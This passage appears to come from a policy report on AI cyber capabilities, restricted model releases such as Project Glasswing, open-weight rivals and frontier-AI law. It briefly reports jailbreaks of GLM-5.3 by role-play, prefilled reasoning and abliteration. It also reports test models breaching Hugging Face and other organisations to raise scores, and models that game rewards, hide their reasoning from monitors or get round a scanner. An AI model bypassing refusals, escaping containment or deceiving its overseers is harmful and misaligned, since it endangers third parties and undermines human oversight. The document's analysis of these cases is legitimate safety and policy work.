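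VulnCheck also asks how the share of findings that firms confirm as real could rise to 94.2% while duplicates and withdrawals multiplied. This is partly because Anthropic counts a finding as real even if somebody else has already reported it, or if the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it because, for example, the program rarely runs that piece of code. The share helps show how often Claude imagines a bug, but it is a poor measure of how many reports are worth a maintainer's time.

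### The cURL reports

cURL, a program that transfers data over the internet and is part of many other products, shows what this means for one maintainer. On 6 November Daniel Stenberg, who maintains it, said that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to decide on nine. So he had rejected 76% of the reports he had ruled on. An earlier batch of five, in May, had contained one real vulnerability.

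If each of the 25 decisions took four hours (an invented figure), Stenberg spent 100 hours to confirm six minor flaws, or nearly 17 hours per flaw. He may think that time well spent, since even a minor flaw can matter in such a widely used program. But a volunteer with a job and a family can't often spare that much time.

cURL may be an unusually hard case, because other researchers had searched it thoroughly before Claude did. Its results can't be generalised to the other 679 projects on Anthropic's summary page. They do show that a high rate of confirmation by outside firms is compatible with a high rate of rejection by the person who has to write the patch.

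### The scanner and the programme for OT

Anthropic (2026) conceded on 8 October that Glasswing had not yet brought "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It announced a broader effort, the Cyber Mission, starting with a free scanner for open-source projects and a programme for defenders of operational technology.

Maintainers who sign up for the scanner receive regular reports, each with a demonstration of the flaw and a proposed patch. Nobody at Anthropic checks the reports first. In a trial on 97 flaws that the scanner had rated high or critical, people confirmed 85, found that 11 were duplicates and rejected one, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic OSS Scanner cerca i bug nel codice open source*. That is much better than Stenberg's result, though Anthropic ran the test itself.

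The scanner shortens Anthropic's queue by moving the checking to the maintainers, who were already short of time. This may still be an improvement for a project with enough staff, because its maintainers can decide whether they want the scans at all. For a project with one overworked volunteer, it mostly adds to the list of reports to check. Anthropic has also set up a $35 million fund to help open-source maintainers, with patching among its priorities (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). However, the fund pays in Claude credits, and maintainers still have to review patches written by a model.

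The OT programme offers Anthropic's models, on-site engineers and research on attackers. It works through suppliers and security firms because plant operators depend on a small number of them for patches. The eleven founding members include Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial controllers, and Dragos. Another member, Hitachi (2026), argues that the owners of essential services should redesign their systems on the assumption that attacks will happen. In *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, Constantin (2026) quotes a description of such systems as "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

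Anthropic's ledger can't show whether this programme works, because it leaves out the proprietary software in most controllers. Operators and their suppliers would have to publish their own figures for anyone to tell, and they have good reasons not to reveal which plants are still vulnerable.

### Too short a head start, or too much alarm?

Anthropic's figures from May suggest that the head start got some flaws fixed but was much too short. Eighteen days before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws in open-source software and knew of patches for 75 of them. It had confirmed another 827 that it hadn't yet reported. That left 1,282 serious flaws with no patch that it knew of, though it thought maintainers had patched some without announcing it. A joint report by three security organisations, which CyberScoop cites, concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed"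 in the near term by attackers who use AI.

Some of the repairs were clearly valuable. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake bank website. The library's maintainers have patched the flaw. A bank that installed the patch benefited from the head start even if it didn't know about Glasswing.

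Garrity thinks Anthropic exaggerated the danger. He has found 442 officially catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and knows of only two that attackers have used. On the podcast Open Source Security (2026), he adds that the number of flaws attackers use isn't growing from year to year, even though the number published has risen sharply.

The small number of attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is also what Anthropic would hope to see if defenders had repaired the flaws in time. Most people also had no access to Mythos Preview during the period Garrity studied, so his figures can't show what would have happened if Anthropic had released it openly in April.

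Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is harder to dismiss. In September he looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. The outside firms agree with Claude's ratings more often, in 88% of cases, but of the 302 findings that Claude rated critical, they gave the same rating to only 170, or 56%. Anthropic replies that maintainers apply project-specific rules that Claude's ratings don't take into account. Even so, the company's early announcements of thousands of serious flaws relied heavily on those ratings.

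The security expert Bruce Schneier grew more critical of Project Glasswing between April and June. In April, in *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, he called the restricted release the kind of responsible disclosure that researchers had long wanted, but complained that the public couldn't judge it without knowing how often the model raised false alarms. Anthropic has since published that rate for the findings that outside firms checked. By June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier 2026), he was calling Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic withheld the details.

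Some evidence supports his view on finding flaws. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, and Anthropic agrees that public models can find large numbers of flaws. Anthropic's stronger claim is about exploiting flaws, and the Firefox tests give better evidence on that. The ledger counts flaws and patches, so it can't show how dangerous it would have been to give the public a tool that turns flaws into attacks.

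Judging by these figures, the head start worked best where the organisation with the model also owned the code and could issue the fix. It worked much less well for open-source projects, where a longer delay would have helped only if somebody had also paid for more people to check reports and write patches. At October's pace, another nine weeks would have allowed about 1,000 more findings to be checked, out of more than 30,000.

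### Who gets to defend themselves first?

Anthropic says that for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A town's waterworks would never qualify by that standard. Choosing partners this way makes sense because a fix by the maker of a widely used program protects every customer, large or small. But the town still depends on its supplier to join the project, find the flaw and send a patch.

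It may also use software that no large partner has any reason to examine. Schneier warned in April that models do best on code similar to their training data, such as browsers and Linux, and are probably weaker on industrial controllers, medical devices and the systems of regional banks. An attacker who knows such equipment well could make up for the model's weakness, so Schneier wanted Anthropic to give access to control engineers and medical device specialists. Dragos, which joined Glasswing in June, also notes that most AI-assisted searches for flaws have focused on IT. The ledger does list a serious flaw in open62541, a library that industrial machines use to exchange data, so the model is of some use in this field.

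Schneier thinks the larger problem is that a private company alone decides which infrastructure to defend first, while people who had no say suffer from its mistakes. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work.

The Stimson Center adds that countries that depend on American models may turn to Chinese ones because Washington can cut off their access, as it did with Fable 5. It also argues that restricting access concentrates power in a few companies and agencies and draws money and attention away from securing critical infrastructure. But it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Its objections are therefore more persuasive against a long restriction than against one of nine weeks, although a short restriction leaves the excluded countries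 little time to fix flaws.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access that security teams have been able to apply for since October. Glasswing's members moved into one of them, Specialized Access. Applying is fairer than waiting for an invitation, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

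OpenAI also restricts its strongest cyber tools to users it has vetted. It announced GPT-5.4-Cyber within days of Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public, then did the same with GPT-6 Cyber in November. In September it promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026), part of this effort is for local governments, water systems, electricity providers and regional banks. Glasswing's first round mostly missed these organisations. A pilot programme will also train state and local defenders to use the models.

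## How much protection does holding a model back buy?

Withholding a model protects people only until attackers can get something comparable elsewhere. If a rival publishes a similar model within months, one developer's restraint may achieve little. Withholding a model also doesn't prevent damage it causes inside the company before release. Both are reasons to doubt that release is the right moment to control a dangerous model.

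### How far behind are open-weight models?

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests. The average gap of 8 points on this index is similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For infrastructure, the lag in cyber skill matters more. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, measures this lag as the number of months between the release of an open model and that of the closed model it matches. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on short tasks as models released four months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found it similar to a model from February. On AISI's simulated office network, GLM-5.2 only got as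 far as a model nearly seven months older. Open models had lagged by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

The real gap may be wider than most tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the general gap by almost a factor of two. The post also says that private tests could exaggerate the gap, because some companies that host open models may run them badly.

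### Kimi K3

A closed model's lead can also vary greatly from one skill to another. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any program on the target. The leading closed models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

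On the office network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models finished six and seven times. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts are affordable. AISI estimated that one full attempt with GLM-5.2 cost $46, about half as much as one with the older Claude models it matched. On a real network, though, defenders might notice the first failure.

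The American models ran without some of their safeguards, so the public gets less from them than these figures suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

### GLM-5.3

The next Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came closer. Z.ai trained it specifically to find flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and released it in August. At the end of September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived" and that attackers could use them.

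*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in 410 attempts at ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced 50 complete exploits and Mythos Preview produced 56. The difference is small enough to be chance. Working with researchers, GLM-5.3 also found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two flaws that were already public into a working exploit. This took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40.

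Anthropic also tested the safeguards and found that the official version of GLM-5.3 refuses openly harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. But a role-playing prompt got past the refusals 64% of the time, and writing the start of the model's reasoning for it worked 92% of the time. After Anthropic edited the weights to remove the tendency to refuse, a technique called abliteration, the model refused only 6% of requests.

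Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This is good evidence that GLM-5.3 is easier to misuse, but people have got past Claude's safeguards in other ways, as the Monterrey intruder did. Outsiders can't abliterate Claude, because they don't have its weights.

Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains when customers distrust free ones. The article adds that running GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed would take an enormous amount of computing power to reach a useful speed. That would stop a teenager with a laptop, but a criminal group could rent that computing power.

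Other testers found a larger gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, but GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar, though not identical, assessment (The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*). In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, while CAISI had estimated about four months. GLM-5.3 seems close to Mythos Preview at writing an exploit for a known flaw, but further behind the newest closed models at completing a whole attack.

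Irregular also found a reason to distrust some test scores. In one set of tests, researchers had planted flaws in open-source code. Code that GLM-5.3 had memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs they examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Memorized code would be less useful to an attacker looking for a real zero-day, because it may contain the same flaw. Closed models also draw on memorized code, which casts doubt on scores for both open and closed models.

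### The answer from supporters of open models

Z.ai first gave selected partners access to GLM-5.3, Baptista and Chen report for Reuters, in language that resembled Anthropic's for Project Glasswing. It also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, believed it was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying an open release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of evaluation with security partners. Publishing them put copies of the model beyond the reach of Z.ai's screening and monitoring.

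Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wants the United States to develop more open models. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) contrasts him with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours more caution. It also cites Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who thinks the clearest argument for openness is that it keeps control of the technology from concentrating in a few hands. Some experts compare open models to Linux, where a large community finds and fixes flaws.

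The comparison with Linux works for faults that users want to remove. Someone who runs a Linux server has good reason to install a patch, but someone who uses a model to attack hospitals will keep the version that helps them do it. Researchers are trying to build models that resist tampering, but so far no method withstands every attempt.

Defenders have also benefited from open models. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their questions triggered the models' security filters, so they used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the ratings organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He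 says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Both claims are plausible, because most hospitals lack the engineers Hugging Face has to run a large model themselves.

### What a few months are worth

A simple formula shows what a lag is worth to defenders. Suppose they fix the same share, f, of the remaining flaws each month, and attackers get a comparable model after L months. The share of flaws still open by then is (1 − f)^L. Here it is for two invented rates of repair and for the ends of AISI's range:

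| Flaws fixed each month | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 21% |
| 2% | 92% | 87% |

At a repair rate of 20% a month, defenders fix more than half of the flaws even during the shorter lag. At 2%, roughly the pace implied by Glasswing's open-source figures up to November, neither lag makes much difference. The objection that rivals will catch up is therefore much stronger where repairs are slow.

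When repairs are slow, doubling their rate protects about as much as doubling the time rivals take to catch up. If 2% of the flaws are repaired each month and rivals are four months behind, either change leaves about 85% of the flaws open when they catch up. A developer can't make its rivals take twice as long, but it can help pay for repairs.

A defender's head start begins when it gets the model, which may be long after the announcement. The companies in Glasswing's first round had more than four months before GLM-5.3 came out. The water and power organisations that joined on 2 June had less than three months. Duke Energy, which had to wait until late summer, had almost no head start over attackers using GLM-5.3.

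The formula also assumes every flaw has the same chance of repair each month, which is optimistic for industrial equipment. Suppose instead that in half of the systems owners fix 40% of the remaining flaws each month, and that they never touch the other half. After four months 56% of all the flaws are still open, and after seven months 51%. The extra three months make little difference because most of the remaining flaws are in equipment that nobody will ever patch.

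Security fixes can also help attackers, as exploit_agent showed. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for six releases of Firefox into working exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Societal adaptation

Fixing flaws is only one way to use the time gained by holding a model back. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two approaches to a dangerous capability. Developers and governments can change which models exist and who can use them, for example by restricting a release. Society can also adapt, which means reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent.

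They argue that the first approach works less well over time, because a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper. By one estimate, training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more groups can afford to build a capable model, the chance grows that one of them will release it without safeguards.

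Bernardi and colleagues sort adaptation by when it interrupts the harm. Avoidance makes an attack harder or less worthwhile to attempt, and their examples for infrastructure include international agreements on justice. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, for instance through networks that share information about attacks. Remedy limits the damage after an attack succeeds, with backup systems and plans for rapid repair.

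Remedy matters most for equipment that nobody will patch. Suppose a town's waterworks fixes none of its software flaws during a four-month lag but trains its staff to run the pumps by hand. If this halves the length of each outage, it also halves the expected disruption from an attack. The waterworks can do this without access to the model, as long as somebody tells it what the model can do.

Adaptation sometimes depends on delay, because people need time to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controls on models, and note that it can either anticipate harm or react to it. Speed limits and safety campaigns, for example, helped reduce pedestrian deaths, but only after many people had died. Delaying a model's release gives operators a chance to prepare before an attack, but the delay is useless if they wait for an attack before they start.

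### Damage before release

The second objection is that a release decision comes too late to prevent some harms. The break-in at Hugging Face in July happened while OpenAI was testing several models, with reduced safeguards, on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well an AI can exploit flaws. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems. The models were looking for data that would raise their score.

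Many news outlets wrote that the models had "gone rogue". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted by the news site Common Dreams, objects to the phrase because the models were carrying out the task they had been given. Woodward and Rogoyski agree, and add that the phrase distracts from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute concludes from the same facts that an AI can cause harm without anyone misusing it. These views are compatible, because OpenAI was responsible for the weak containment and the models still did something it had not wanted.

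Anthropic also disclosed, at the end of July, that its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, some as early as April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model put a malicious program in a public code library, and it ran on 15 systems. One of the models involved, Claude Opus 4.7, was already on sale, so keeping models from the public would not have addressed the cause. Woodward and Rogoyski also cite a BBC report of 6 August that Meta had become the latest company to say its AI had hacked another company.

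These cases show a problem for critics who want thorough tests before release. A thorough test needs realistic targets and a model without its safeguards, and both make the test more dangerous if the model gets out. Critics who demand better tests therefore have to demand better containment too, and the developer should put it in place before testing.

Some supporters of regulation want governments to examine what AI companies do internally. Wildeford says officials need to see what developers are building and can't rely only on tests just before a commercial release. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise think regulators pay too much attention to the terms of release and too little to how companies contain and use their models. They regard containment as a discipline any organisation can practise, though OpenAI's experience suggests that even a well-funded one can get it wrong.

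Despite this objection, developers need release controls as well as containment, because the two deal with different dangers. Hugging Face detected and contained a single intrusion, and OpenAI could stop its own test. If the same models had been available as open weights with their refusals removed, nobody could have stopped every copy.

### Models that may never be released

According to Mills, by late November many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Her sources say these models are far more powerful than anything the public can use, and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests.

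They give two main reasons. The first is that more capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in training, including by getting around safeguards. The second is that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. One researcher told her that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

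The sources are anonymous and the models are secret, so outsiders can't check how common this behaviour is. But it fits what the companies have published, including OpenAI's report in July on the long-running model that got round a scanner.

One proposal is for the companies to keep such models to themselves and offer the public products built with them, for example in science and mathematics. An unreleased version of Claude has already helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and people can study the proof without having the model.

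Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and this is a good reason not to treat holding a model back as a solution. The company would still give the model computers, code and tasks, each of which gives it an opportunity to escape. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company's responsibility starts in training. Keeping a model internal also doesn't stop a rival from publishing something similar later, so the extra time still has to be used for repairs and better containment.

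### What waiting costs

Withholding a model keeps it from most defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face could use an open model when closed ones refused to help, but a defender who needed the most capable model might have had no substitute. Access can also end suddenly. Woodward and Rogoyski note that when Anthropic switched off two models in June after the American order, users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy.

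A calculation with invented figures shows when the loss to defenders outweighs the protection. Suppose attackers cause 10 outages a month without a new model and 15 with it, and these numbers fall in proportion to the share of flaws that defenders fix. If the model is public, defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month. The developer could instead withhold the model for four months, after which attackers get it and repairs continue at 10% a month.

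| Policy | Repairs in the first four months | Outages in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 10% a month | 108 |
| Withhold, with selected defenders working as fast as everyone would have | 10% a month | 90 |
| Withhold, with slower repairs | 2% a month | 118 |

On these figures, withholding the model prevents outages only if defenders fix more than about 5% of the flaws each month during the delay. Defenders can reach that rate if the developer releases the model only to the right people, but probably not if it keeps the model from everyone.

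Public access to Mythos Preview would have brought open-source maintainers more reports but no more people to check them, so Glasswing's slow repairs do not prove that the third row describes Glasswing. The third row more plausibly describes an organisation that runs its own unusual software, has engineers ready to repair it and is waiting for access to the model.

Holding a model back also deprives the public of benefits unrelated to security. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of restricting what a model knows about viruses, which may hinder a terrorist but also a student or a scientist looking for a treatment. A delay of a few months mostly postpones such benefits, but a permanent ban on release would eliminate many of them unless the company shared enough of what the model produced.

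Finally, outsiders learn less about a model they can't use. Irregular and Epoch AI could study GLM-5.3 closely, and anyone who doubts Anthropic's report can download the model and repeat the public tests. Few people could test Mythos Preview that way in April. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some companies' warnings about their own models serve partly as advertising, which is hard to rule out when few outsiders can test the models. Giving independent testers early access reduces the problem without giving the model to attackers.

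## Who can stop a release, and what does the law require first?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to hold back Mythos Preview and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, respectively. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor any of the US states with a law on frontier models requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model. The EU requires developers to reduce large-scale risks but lets them judge how far to reduce them. California, New York and Illinois mainly require them to publish their plans and assessments. The most forceful intervention so far, which took Claude Fable 5 away from its users in June, relied on export law.

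### Four laws compared

Each law covers models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The state laws set this threshold ten times as high as the EU does.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Filing 2027, framework and audits 2028 |
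| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Any provider of such a model | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Duty before release | Assess and mitigate systemic risk | Publish a summary of the risk assessment, at the latest on release | Same, with a disclosure statement on file | Same as New York |
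| Harm that counts | Serious effects on health, safety, security or society | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Can an authority stop a release on safety grounds? | It can restrict or recall a model, but developers need no prior approval | No | No | No |

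### The EU's duty to reduce risk

Only the EU places a direct duty on developers to reduce harm. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to test them against deliberate attempts at misuse and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). The duty covers risks from developing the model, so it could apply to an accident during internal testing.

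The definition of systemic risk, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, includes reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or security that can spread at scale. A blackout across several countries would clearly count, but the failure of one town's waterworks probably would not unless the same flaw exposed many towns. The computation threshold may change, since the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes it as under review.

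The Act doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough, which Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* calls a critical weakness. A voluntary code of practice adds detail. According to the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a company that signs the code must finish assessing and mitigating the risks two weeks before it puts a model on the EU market. It may go ahead only if the remaining risk is acceptable, which the company judges for itself. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, but Meta had not by May, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

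Since 2 August the Commission's AI Office has been able to check these judgements. It can demand documents, then evaluate the model itself, with access to source code if necessary. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission may request further mitigation. Under *Article 93*, it may also request that a company restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Christoph reads "request" here as a power to require action, backed by fines. The maximum fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. CMS writes that this maximum also applies to a company that refuses the Commission access to its model, but Christoph gives a lower maximum for such a refusal, 1% or €7.5 million.

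The EU can legally stop a release, but it would have to learn of the danger in time, and a developer that is satisfied with its own assessment doesn't have to wait for the AI Office's. Christoph notes that the unit responsible for the riskiest models is small, and cites a recommendation that the EU expand its supervisory staff to at least 160 by 2030. The Commission's record with large online platforms suggests it will move gradually. It opened several cases within months of gaining similar powers over those platforms, but imposed no fines in the first year.

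Someone may also attack European infrastructure with a model that isn't sold in Europe. CMS finds it unclear whether the Act would cover a model if its developer blocks it in the EU but someone elsewhere uses it to break into European systems. It was also unclear in April whether the AI Office had access to Mythos Preview.

### What the states count as a catastrophe

The three state laws share a definition of catastrophic risk that leaves out many attacks on infrastructure. In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the California law, the definition applies only if the model causes the amount of harm shown in the table and does one of three things: gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or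 supervision".

A human intruder directed Claude throughout the Monterrey break-in. If such an intruder then cut off a hospital's water and 60 patients died, the cyberattack clause would apparently not cover the attack, because a person was supervising the model. The clause would be more likely to cover an attack in which a system like exploit_agent acted without anyone approving the individual steps. A developer could therefore meet the legal minimum without assessing how much its model helps human attackers, even though people have directed most AI-assisted attacks so far. The large developers make this assessment voluntarily.

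The financial threshold excludes other cases. Suppose an attack leaves a town of 20,000 people without water for a week, at a cost of $200 per person per day (an invented figure). The total is $28 million, less than 3% of the required $1 billion. At the same cost per person, the attack would have to cut off water to about 714,000 people for a week to reach the threshold. Even then, a court might not treat all of that cost as damage to property.

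### Publishing plans and keeping to them

Under all three laws, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets danger thresholds, reduces risk and decides whether to release a model. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessment before or when it releases a model. If it publishes the summary on release day, outsiders have no time to object beforehand. A release to selected defenders probably requires a summary too. The laws exempt sharing a model only when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, and the companies in Project Glasswing used Mythos to examine their own software.

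The laws penalise a developer that breaks its own framework, but they don't set a maximum level of risk. If a company promises to withhold any model that can attack a power grid unaided and then releases one, a state attorney general can seek a penalty. A company that promises only to "consider" the risk faces little risk of a penalty. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague, and the published frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded already had few firm limits.

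The penalties are small for companies of this size. A million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue at which the full duties begin. In the earlier hypothetical example, a delay cost a developer $300 million, so a fine of a million would hardly affect its decision. New York originally set its maximums at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but cut them to $1 million and $3 million in an amendment that also adopted California's revenue threshold (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the softening partly to pressure from the technology industry. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as "a very light-touch approach" compared with an earlier bill the governor had vetoed.

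The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from deploying a model without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not safety. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, on top of any fees owed.

Illinois goes further in checking what companies publish. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that the governor signed the act on 6 July, making Illinois the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version from before the signing, bars the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer and bars the developer from making payment depend on the result. Under that version, the auditor sees unredacted documents, judges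 whether the company has complied with the law, and assesses its internal controls. The auditor could therefore approve a company that faithfully follows a weak framework, and has no power to delay a release.

The states also have some rules that apply before a model is released. In California, a large developer must send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

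The break-in at Hugging Face might not have been such an incident. Three of the four legal categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

### How the US government stopped Fable 5

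The US government used a different kind of law, export controls, against Fable 5. On 12 June, three days after the public release, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter applied to exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere, including those living in the United States. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the reported reason was that someone had found a way past the safeguards, which gave users the model's full ability to find zero-days and write exploits.

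The letter allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the company had no quick way to determine its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter, on 26 June, let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees use the more specialised model. International users got Fable 5 back on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

Lawyers cited by Woodward and Rogoyski think this was the first time a government had enforced export controls against access to a running model. Until then, a foreigner's remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export, so the legal basis is open to argument. The government published no criteria for its decision and at first made no exception for allies. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

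The episode shows that a government can get a closed model withdrawn within days. But an export rule is poorly suited to protecting infrastructure. It restricts users by nationality, although Americans can also attack water systems, and it excludes foreign hospitals and power companies that want to repair their software. If Anthropic had published the weights, the government could not have used the rule to recall the model.

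### Clearance and a voluntary accord

OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners that summer until the Commerce Department cleared it. The June executive order had made evaluation voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen Fable 5 switched off and had good reason to wait for approval. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

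On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord and the Illinois law both call for an outside check on a developer's work, but only the accord is voluntary, so a company that dropped its auditor under it would face embarrassment rather than a fine.

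The administration prefers this kind of arrangement to a statute. Just Security reports that the administration's March policy framework discourages Congress from overseeing frontier AI and would override state laws on the subject. The administration wants the United States to stay ahead of China, which the article calls an understandable goal, and fears that regulation would slow American companies. Levi and colleagues also describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork. The burden is modest so far because the three states have copied most of their definitions from one another, but a company must still track different deadlines.

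Its critics answer that a government without rules still interferes, but case by case, as it did with Fable 5. The Cato Institute fears that officials could use a licence to punish companies they dislike. That risk is at least as great with an unpublished standard, and Just Security notes that the administration was already openly at odds with Anthropic. A statute with written criteria and a right of appeal could protect a developer from officials as well as protecting the public.

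### The case for a power to pause

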